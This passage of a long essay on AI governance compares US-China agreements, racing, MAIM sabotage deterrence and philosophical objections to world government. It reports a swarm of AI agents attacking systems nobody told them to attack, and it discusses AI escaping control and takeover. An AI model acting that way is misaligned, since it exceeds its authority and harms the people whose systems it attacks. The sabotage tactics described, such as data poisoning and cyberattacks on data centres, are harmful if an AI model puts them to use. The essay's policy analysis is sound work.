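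The MIRI agreement would also constrain states that don't join. Only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and members would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against its development elsewhere. Those measures would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues note that this goes further than the corresponding commitment in the NPT, in which nuclear-armed states promise not to help others get the bomb. They argue that the stronger commitment is justified because the world could not survive even one breach.

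The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. Signs of this might include years of demonstrated success in alignment research, strong controls against misuse and a development project under global monitoring. So the agreement might eventually lead to a body similar to MAGIC.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would leave out the halt. They argue that disarmament suits nuclear weapons because a state that builds fewer missiles has more money for hospitals and schools. A state that gives up advanced AI loses a weapon and also the medicines, inventions and wealth that the technology might bring. They conclude that neither country would accept disarmament.

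The two countries could also share their AI models, because a trained model can be copied at almost no cost and one country's use of it does not interfere with another's. If the leader in a race handed over its best model, the other side would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage. But each government would have to trust the other not to share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose to solve this by merging leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek into one laboratory, which they call OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it so that it stayed ahead of every competitor. It would produce one basic model and adapt it separately for each country.

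The two countries would also have to split the computing power for running the model about equally, since a model is of little use to a state with one ten-thousandth of its rival's compute. This is much harder than sharing models because chips cannot be copied for free. If most of the world's capacity is in the United States, Washington would have to give up a large part of its advantage or help China build about as much capacity.

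A joint laboratory would not remove the temptation to cheat either. Each government would receive the best available model and could secretly improve it. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory's talent and resources to keep it ahead of any secret project, but they do not propose to forbid one. The laboratory might even speed AI up, because it would pool the best researchers and the money of two governments. But if neither country could fall behind the other, both would be freer to let the laboratory spend longer on safety.

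| | Plan A | MIRI agreement | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Runaway automated research, and later any AI above the level of top human experts | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Nothing directly |
| **Research** | Companies publish their methods, and governments ban the most dangerous work | Members ban work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens the checks | Researchers from both countries share it |
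| **Other countries** | Receive AI services and a share of the wealth if they join | Lose access to AI chips if they stay out | Have no stated role |
| **When it ends** | About 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | When the danger has passed, perhaps after decades | No set date |

### Objections and replies

Some critics reject the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The journalist Timothy Lee is one of them, and he finds Plan A too implausible to discuss on its own terms. Mowshowitz takes the plan seriously but agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose it.

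People who expect superintelligence soon have the opposite worry, that a deal would come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, yet in the story the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. His team has run about 100 war games on AI, and the players quite often agreed on a drastic shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes an agreement harder to enforce, because once dangerous models exist, a treaty must control who runs them as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

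Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American rules could, for example, require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. He believes this would slow China too, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress. This plan would avoid waiting for a treaty, but it assumes the United States can move without China. Those who think the race is a prisoner's dilemma would expect China to use the time to catch up.

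#### The American lead

A deal that stopped both countries where they stand could lock in an American lead, and Beijing would have little reason to sign it. All three proposals avoid this by giving China something. Under Plan A, China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up. MIRI's proposal lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, and Goldstein and Salib would share the best model outright.

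Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that American politicians are most likely to refuse the concessions that would attract Beijing, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo replies that Americans have their own reasons to accept a deal. He says a race could start a world war, and could also leave a president and a chief executive fighting over who commands an army of AIs, which would probably damage democracy. He admits that the likely winner of that fight would have less reason to agree, and he and his coauthors expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan.

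It is also unclear whether China thinks it is losing. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the blogger 1a3orn put the American lead in models at about eight months but noted that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. Kokotajlo answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind always has more to gain from one.

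That reply shows only that one of the two countries would want an agreement at a time, and a treaty needs both. Their relative positions cannot give them a shared reason to agree, because whatever makes a deal more attractive to one makes it less attractive to the other. Fear of losing control of AI could, because losing control threatens both the leader and the follower. The case for a limited agreement therefore depends heavily on both governments coming to believe in that danger, which Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not yet take very seriously.

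#### Power for governments

Critics also fear that governments would misuse the powers needed to enforce an agreement. Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy and once worked for the British government, objects that Plan A would let a small elite decide which research is allowed and give the state tools for repression. He thinks governments were more responsible than companies for the worst crimes of the past, so moving power from companies to governments would not solve the problem.

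The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that the companies would stay private and that the US government can already inspect data centres, commandeer companies under emergency law and block the release of models. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what American officials can see now. This is a fair reply to the charge of nationalisation. But permanent equipment for reading everything that passes through a data centre is more dangerous than a legal power that officials use occasionally, especially if most of the economy runs on AI.

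1a3orn reports that under Plan A, consumers could use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power with a guarantee that nobody keeps their data, while up to 100 billion could operate without that guarantee. At those limits, about one part in a million of the world's AI capacity would be fully private. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse if one country or company won the race. But a government that had installed the monitors could keep them and drop the privacy rules without any penalty under the deal.

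Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their proposed agreement too, since it centralises chips and tracks researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because the first superintelligence might otherwise be controlled by between one and ten people. This argument is persuasive only if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. Otherwise, the agreement would certainly increase state power in order to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

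#### Countries outside the deal

Supporters of Plan A disagree about how much the rest of the world matters. Alexander calls including other countries a nice gesture, since none of them can do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo says the deal could not stay bilateral for long, because other states are building AI and hold large parts of the chip supply chain. In the story, most major countries join a "Consortium" within a year or two. They receive data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth it produces.

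Kokotajlo's view fits the evidence better. MIRI estimates that someone else would catch up only a couple of years after a bilateral halt, and sooner if companies or researchers moved abroad. Some of these countries would also have to accept real burdens. One reader Mowshowitz quotes could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, particularly if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily strike it.

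### How much authority the plans would create

The joint laboratory would create the least formal authority, since it could not give orders to either government or to any outside company. Its power would come from owning the best AI in the world. If it built superintelligence first, its board might end up governing in practice. Forethought warns of this risk for shared projects in general.

The MIRI agreement would be a treaty for the United States and China, since they would run the council and nobody could outvote them both. A third country could decline to join, but it would still lose access to advanced chips and face sanctions or worse if it tried to build superintelligence. It would be subject to rules that it could not lawfully escape and that two foreign governments enforced. That is close to a world government over a single industry, though one run by the two most powerful countries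 it governs.

Plan A is harder to classify. It rejects a global regulator and would have each country police its own companies, but regulators would still need to agree on what to forbid. 1a3orn points out that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not. The US president and Xi Jinping shout at each other and exchange threats until Xi gives in. By then, each could wreck much of the other country's economy by triggering the destruction of its data centres. 1a3orn doubts that either government would enter such an arrangement without knowing how disputes would end.

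Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that bargaining in the open would still be better than the present race. But any formal procedure would need a rule for who prevails when the two powers disagree. If neither will accept being overruled, they must bargain case by case. A tie-breaking vote or a neutral judge could settle disagreements, but either would be a small part of the higher authority that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

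The deal would also grow in scope. To stop one country from outgrowing the other, the governments in the story limit economic growth to one doubling a year and confine much AI-driven industry to zones that all parties monitor. Around 2040, once the governments are sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. If the American and Chinese AIs then acted together, they would come close to being what Bostrom calls a singleton. Much of this later stage appears only in an epilogue, and the earlier limits on training and research could work without it.

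## The case for competing or deterring instead of agreeing

A world authority and a limited agreement would both require China to accept limits on AI and keep to them. Many American officials and AI executives doubt that it would. Some conclude that the United States and its allies should stay ahead. Others think the two powers can hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers them.

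### The argument for staying ahead

The case for keeping a lead runs as follows:

1. China will go on developing advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. If China signed an agreement, it would break it when that paid, and the United States might find out too late.
3. A country that is well ahead can hold back a dangerous system until it is safe, but a country with a rival close behind cannot.
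4. Whoever builds the most powerful AI will have great power over everyone else, so it matters whether the winner is a democracy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied on the first claim in September 2026 when he said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, the best reply is to race too, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. But scholars disagree about how determined China is.

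The fourth claim assumes that a lead in AI translates into power over other countries. Mateusz, who researched the case for racing on behalf of the group Convergence Analysis, is sceptical. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will, and its advantage over China is much smaller. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model while the other uses more AI in its factories, and a country with a clever model still needs minerals, energy and engineers to build drones.

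Amodei expects AI to make up for such shortages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, ten million working on drone manufacture alone. A country three years behind could then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. So this claim, like Hobbes's case for a common power, is most persuasive to people who expect a decisive advantage.

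### What Amodei argues now

Two essays made the argument prominent in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States needed a comfortable lead, part of which it could give up to make superintelligence safe. In October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI and use it to secure military superiority. The coalition would also offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

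By June 2026 the proposal for the coalition had become more detailed. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend each other with AI and reject its use for repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and others could join if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei hopes that the whole world eventually will, which would be global governance through competition. But China would have to change how it governs its own people to join, so the coalition is unlikely to end the race with China soon.

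Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He gave two reasons for changing his mind in September 2026: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He therefore proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

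Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed laws to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A month later he supported a verifiable global freeze, which is compatible with this position because he also questioned whether such an agreement could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He thinks that without an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

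### Winning as American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts it with the policy of the Biden administration, which saw AI as a race that a country could lead but might never finish. Biden's officials restricted China's access to chips and promoted safety at home. The Trump administration assumes that the race has a winner, and promises in the Action Plan that winning will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Under this doctrine, safety matters mainly where it affects who wins. The administration narrowed the government's safety work to subjects such as cybersecurity and alignment, where a failure could threaten national security.

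Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the goal was to get as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware. The administration therefore became more willing than Biden's to let Chinese companies use American technology, believing this would preserve American leverage. Amodei disagrees, comparing AI to nuclear weapons rather than to an export industry. In January 2026 he likened selling Nvidia's chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", Futurism reported.

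Both sides of this dispute want the United States to win, but one side means having most of the world's customers, and the other means being far enough ahead to delay a dangerous model. A country can have the customers without that lead. If it wins them by selling chips to China, it gives up some of the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei supposed that the United States was two years ahead and suggested that it might spend six months of that lead on safety. Scher and colleagues estimate a lead of about six months, and 1a3orn estimates about eight. Spending the same share of an eight-month lead would allow only two months for safety. Even all eight months would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei now says could greatly reduce the risk.

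Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that even two years would be too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

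Supporters of a US lead hope to lengthen it, mainly by keeping chips from China. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. But Lawfare points out that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that Chinese models now account for about 61 per cent of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. The Chinese models are popular partly because of their price, though, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions.

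Compute may also be a better measure of the American lead than models are. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, extra compute can run more AI researchers, so the United States could slow down for a while and still outpace China later. This advantage would be less reassuring if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

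tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on American models in this way, they would slow down too. This makes a slowdown by the United States alone look safer, though nobody knows how quickly Chinese companies could learn to do without American models.

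A longer lead would still help only if the leader used it to slow down, and the leader has strong reasons not to. An American company that delays a model may lose its customers to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. Bessent's argument that the United States can't pause because China won't also applies to a lead of any size, even two years.

Amodei would use the law to make the leader slow down. Inspectors inside the companies would check that they kept their promises, and common limits would keep careful companies from losing to careless ones. The companies cannot arrange all of this themselves, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Anthropic has already let in outside evaluators, and a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general, recommended similar steps for the industry. In July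 2026, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help make a verifiable slowdown possible, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

These are signs that parts of the industry would accept a slowdown. But Congress has not passed the law that Amodei wants, and his plan depends on a government whose Treasury Secretary says the country cannot pause. Until that changes, a lead gives the United States time to work on safety, but no one is required to use it that way.

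### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that trying to win the race outright would be a mistake. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They think China would try to stop an American superintelligence project before it was finished. The United States could dictate terms to China if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. They think the United States would try to stop a Chinese project for the same reasons.

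Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It challenges the Hobbesian premise that only a power above both states could deter a breach, since under MAIM the threat of punishment comes from the rival. They also consider a voluntary halt hopeless, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

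#### What each side threatens

The main target is a project that hands AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

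A rival could escalate its response in stages. It would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performed badly. If that was not enough, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. It could then strike the building with missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. At the extreme, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

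#### What each side must see

For deterrence to work, each side must know roughly what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that a spy would need only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging service Slack. They also propose inspections, which a state could demand by threatening sabotage. An AI might inspect a data centre's code and report only whether the project was within the agreed limits, without revealing secrets.

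#### Why each side would hold back

A government that expects its rival to wreck an AI project has little reason to pay for it. Protecting the project would be very hard. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

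Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers and works without long negotiations as long as both sides understand it. But keeping it stable would take some cooperation. They want each state to make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They also suggest an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

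#### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What it is meant to prevent** | The use of weapons that a state already has | The completion of a dangerous AI |
| **When a state carries out the threat** | After the other side attacks | Before the other side's project succeeds |
| **What sets it off** | A nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
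| **What the threatened side loses** | Its cities and most of its people | A training run or a data centre, unless the conflict spreads |

A threat to ruin a training run is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country, because a government might carry it out. But it is also less frightening, so a state that would never risk its cities might risk a data centre for a chance at a decisive advantage.

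Nuclear history also gives a reason for doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases to show how far fear of a rival's rise can drive people. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons.

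### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded in 2025 with *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, which questioned whether states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or agree on what would justify an attack. An AI project has no single moment that corresponds to a missile launch. In *Refining MAIM*, published the same year, David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI agreement, added that a red line is useless if crossing it leaves the rival too little time to respond. If automated research could produce superintelligence within weeks, the rival might run out of time while still checking its intelligence reports.

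Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with unclear red lines by discussing them in advance and using inspections to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. This is reasonable, but deterrence would then need much of the verification that a treaty needs. A red line set early enough to leave time to respond would also forbid some work that companies want to do now.

Sabotage may fail as well. A state could spread a project over many sites or keep copies of its models and methods, then rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see. This is a good answer for now, but it will weaken if better algorithms continue to reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help when development no longer depends on a few large sites.

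Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned of escalation. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The plan addresses this risk by relying on cyberattacks, many of which leave few traces, and by keeping data centres away from cities in case missiles are used.

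That reply depends on cyberattacks continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. AI could itself make projects that resistant by improving computer security. The paper also expects deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will lead states to accept more openness and verification, so that they can develop stronger AI without provoking an attack. MAIM would then be a route to a limited agreement. Plan A, with its exposed data centres, already relies on the same threat.

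Deterrence is harder to combine with Amodei's strategy. He wants AI companies to protect their models from major foreign threats, but MAIM works only if a rival superpower can break in. Hendrycks and colleagues would secure companies against terrorists, but they think keeping out a superpower is unrealistic and trying to would make an attack more likely. A growing American lead could also make an attack more likely. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

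## The case that a world government would be the greater danger

Most advocates of competition or deterrence doubt that China would keep an agreement. Opponents of world government argue that even if every country kept its word, a power strong enough to stop the United States and China from racing could also oppress everyone, and no other power could stop it.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) set three conditions for abolishing war. Every state should be a republic, the republics should form a federation, and each country should let foreigners visit in peace. The federation would protect its members' freedom but could not force laws on them. Although Kant thought a world republic was the rational goal, he preferred separate states, even at some risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He expected such a power to become a "soulless despotism"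 and to bring peace only in the "graveyard of freedom".

Kant considered a government despotic if it both made the laws and carried them out, because it could then treat the public will as its own. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, explains why he thought despotism would be harder to avoid in a world state than in an ordinary one. Kant relied on public debate to push rulers towards reform, and few people would stay interested in a government so remote from their lives. A world ruler would also have no foreign enemies. A king who fears his neighbours needs a rich country, so he has to leave industry and commerce some freedom, and that freedom helps his subjects become politically enlightened.

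If Kant was right, rivalry between states threatens peace but also protects freedom. Advanced AI might weaken that protection even without a world government. If data centres and robots produced most of a country's wealth, its rulers could compete with other states without free or educated citizens.

The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld reads Kant as rejecting only a world state created by violence. On her reading, he could have accepted one that countries joined freely. Fang replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic. Other critics say that Kant's doubts about large states reflect his limited historical experience. Wendt's example of India supports them, since India is a very large democracy. But India has foreign rivals, so it does not show what would happen to a government without any.

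### How tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan also thinks foreign rivals limit tyranny. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), is about governments that tried to control nearly all of life to remake human nature. The three largest, in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, killed about 110 million civilians by the estimates he cites. None stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

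He thinks it was largely luck. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they starved millions of people, so misrule did not bring these governments down. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The other two regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to go on as before. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

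Caplan believes that such leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then misses new ideas and may become too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind, and its future leaders would never see a better way to live.

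Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
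| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's estimate is 250 times higher with one country than with as many as today. Much of that difference follows from the definition, because a world government can hardly exist if the number of countries never falls. The 25 per cent figure is more informative, but Caplan admits that it involves guesswork and that he had few cases to learn from. He also wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone who feared for their own future after reading the chapter was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the overall chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using a calculation it calls highly simplified.

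#### What AI could change

Caplan doubted that better surveillance alone would make tyranny last longer. Secret police could already frighten the public, he argued, and the real threat to a regime came from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. He was more worried about technology that could detect what officials were thinking or keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

AI could have similar effects. It could search every official's messages and behaviour for signs of doubt. Automated weapons and AI administrators could replace soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order. If the founders of a regime could reliably fix an AI's goals, they could also leave it in charge after their deaths, so that no reformer like Gorbachev would succeed them. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns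 that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree.

| What has ended or softened tyrannies | Example | Why it might fail under a world government with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Nazi Germany, 1945 | No foreign army exists. |
| Popular resistance | Eastern Europe, 1989 | AI finds the organisers early, and automated police do not change sides. |
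| A less committed successor | The Soviet Union after Stalin | AI screens the candidates or takes over from the leader. |
| Comparison with freer countries | Soviet officials who saw the West | No freer country exists. |

National governments, including whichever one won the race, would have the same AI tools. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might therefore protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy but would have at least a modest chance of decaying, with no free country left outside it. He thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the world, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly.

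This reply is much less persuasive to people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, because they think a global tyranny could arise even if the world's states stay separate for now. People who agree with Caplan have more reason to fear a world government. They also have less need of one, because they do not expect any country to win the race outright.

### One mistake everywhere

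Even a well-meaning world authority would apply its mistakes to everyone. If it required every laboratory to use the same faulty AI safety test, all the AIs that passed might share a hidden flaw, and no country would be using a different test that could find it. Excessive caution would also be hard to detect. If the authority banned a harmless line of medical research, nobody would know which treatments the ban had prevented.

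Caplan argues that governments should stay in competition because they treat people better when people can leave and take their money with them, and because countries that try different policies help each other find out which ones work. He also notes that dictatorships are bad at noticing danger because their subjects are afraid to report it. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Officials in a despotic AI authority might hide signs that a system was escaping control out of the same fear.

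The danger would be greatest if the authority built its own AI. Forethought warns that the authority's governing board would control that AI. The board's mistakes could then become the AI's too.

The best reply is that trying many approaches helps only if the world survives the failures. Suppose each project to build superintelligence has an independent 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that kills everyone. The total risk is 5 per cent with one project, about 23 per cent with five and about 40 per cent with ten. Variety is still better when a mistake harms only one country and the others learn from it.

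This reply supports an authority that controls only the few activities that could kill everyone and leaves other policy to separate countries, but a narrow authority can grow. Caplan predicted that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI agency could expand further, because officials could cite the danger of AI to justify regulating almost any industry that relied on it.

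### A government without a community

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that a world government could work. Niebuhr (1942) criticised both the idealists who were planning a single global government and the realists who doubted that it was possible. In *The Illusion of World Government* (Foreign Affairs, 1949), he argued that a constitution cannot create a community, because governments depend on people who already trust each other enough to obey common laws. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers but not with half the population. An American writing in The Spectator during the Second World War (*Factors of Cohesion*) similarly argued that a world community has to grow and "cannot be manufactured".

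Niebuhr did not think that fear of nuclear war would create such a community. He knew of many peoples who had united against a common enemy, but none who had united out of fear of each other. His point also applies to the AI race if what Americans and Chinese fear is each other's AI. An AI that had escaped everyone's control might be a common enemy. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright's remark that an invasion from space would make world government respectable overnight. But a rogue superintelligence might leave no time to found a government, and a weaker AI might not frighten people enough to unite them.

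Niebuhr's critics can point out that governments have often helped create the communities they rule. Nineteenth-century France used schools and military service to turn peasants who spoke other languages into French citizens. The countries of the European Union, many of them old enemies, built common institutions before their citizens felt much common loyalty. Both processes took decades, though, and the French state already controlled the territory it was trying to unite.

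In *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, Sabella finds some hope in Niebuhr's own view that people need community as well as freedom. According to the World Government Research Network, the international relations scholar Campbell Craig goes further, arguing that Niebuhr and other leading realists either came to see the importance of moving towards a world government or should have done so.

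An authority over AI alone would also need less loyalty than a full world state, since it would not have to tax people or send them to war. But it would need the power to overrule the American or Chinese government on a matter of national survival. Common loyalty would matter most in such a dispute, and very few Americans or Chinese today would side with a foreign inspector against their own government.

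### The danger of getting there

Rousseau's worry about the revolution needed to unite Europe also applies to AI, because an attempt to put the United States and China under one authority could cause a war or speed up the race.

If the two governments announced that a world authority would freeze AI development in two years, each would have a reason to build as much as possible before then, because the freeze would preserve any lead it had. Each would also worry about who would control the authority. If Beijing thought Americans would dominate it, joining would look like surrender. A global project that one side expected to dominate could also provoke the threats of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

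The authority would be most vulnerable while it was being set up, because either country could still destroy it. A government that expected to lose its freedom of action might attack before that happened.

Careful planning could reduce these risks. The two powers could limit their largest training runs before negotiating anything permanent, so that neither gained by racing ahead during the talks. They could also give the authority inspectors first and enforcement powers later, after both had seen how it behaved. Caplan thinks countries will either move towards world government democratically or not at all, and if he is right, war is less likely. But a transition gradual enough to be safe might finish too late to affect the race.

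### Dividing the power

Some supporters of world government think good design can prevent despotism. Koenig-Archibugi (2024) argues that a democratic world state is achievable and could last without becoming a tyranny. He also thinks it would give people more control over cross-border harm and coercion.

Deudney is more cautious about creating a world state. *Bounding Power* (2007) draws on a long republican tradition in which people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, meaning a ruler whom nothing restrains. He uses "negarchy" for an order between the two, in which members restrain each other without a ruler above them.

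Deudney's main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight each other and left foreign policy to a federal government with a small army and divided branches, but they kept their own militias. He thinks countries in the nuclear age also need much stronger mutual restraints.

An AI authority on this model would divide its powers so that nobody could use all of them. One body could set the limits, another could carry out inspections, and a court could hear complaints against both. National governments would keep their armed forces. The authority's powers could expire after a few years unless its members renewed them, and its rules could forbid it to build advanced AI. This last rule would distinguish the authority from MAGIC, which could become extremely powerful through its monopoly on advanced AI.

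The American example also shows the limits of divided power. The union broke down in civil war after seven decades, and until then the states' independence had helped protect slavery. An AI authority with many checks would have a similar weakness. If it needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing to act, it would be unlikely to oppress either country, but it could not stop a breakout by one of them.

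Divided powers are also of little use if nobody can tell when a government has broken the rules. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have comparable minds. If the authority relied on a superintelligent AI to make its decisions, judges and voters might be unable to assess those decisions. This is another reason to keep the authority from using the most powerful AI, though the authority might then struggle to police companies or governments that used such AI secretly.

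### Weighing tyranny against the race

These dangers alone do not settle whether a world authority is worth having. Bostrom defends strong global governance by comparing its dangers with those of doing without it. According to a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about his proposals, he would agree that totalitarianism is an astronomical risk. Caplan also accepts that the risks must be compared. He writes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he thinks people often exaggerate such threats and that "unification itself" may be more dangerous.

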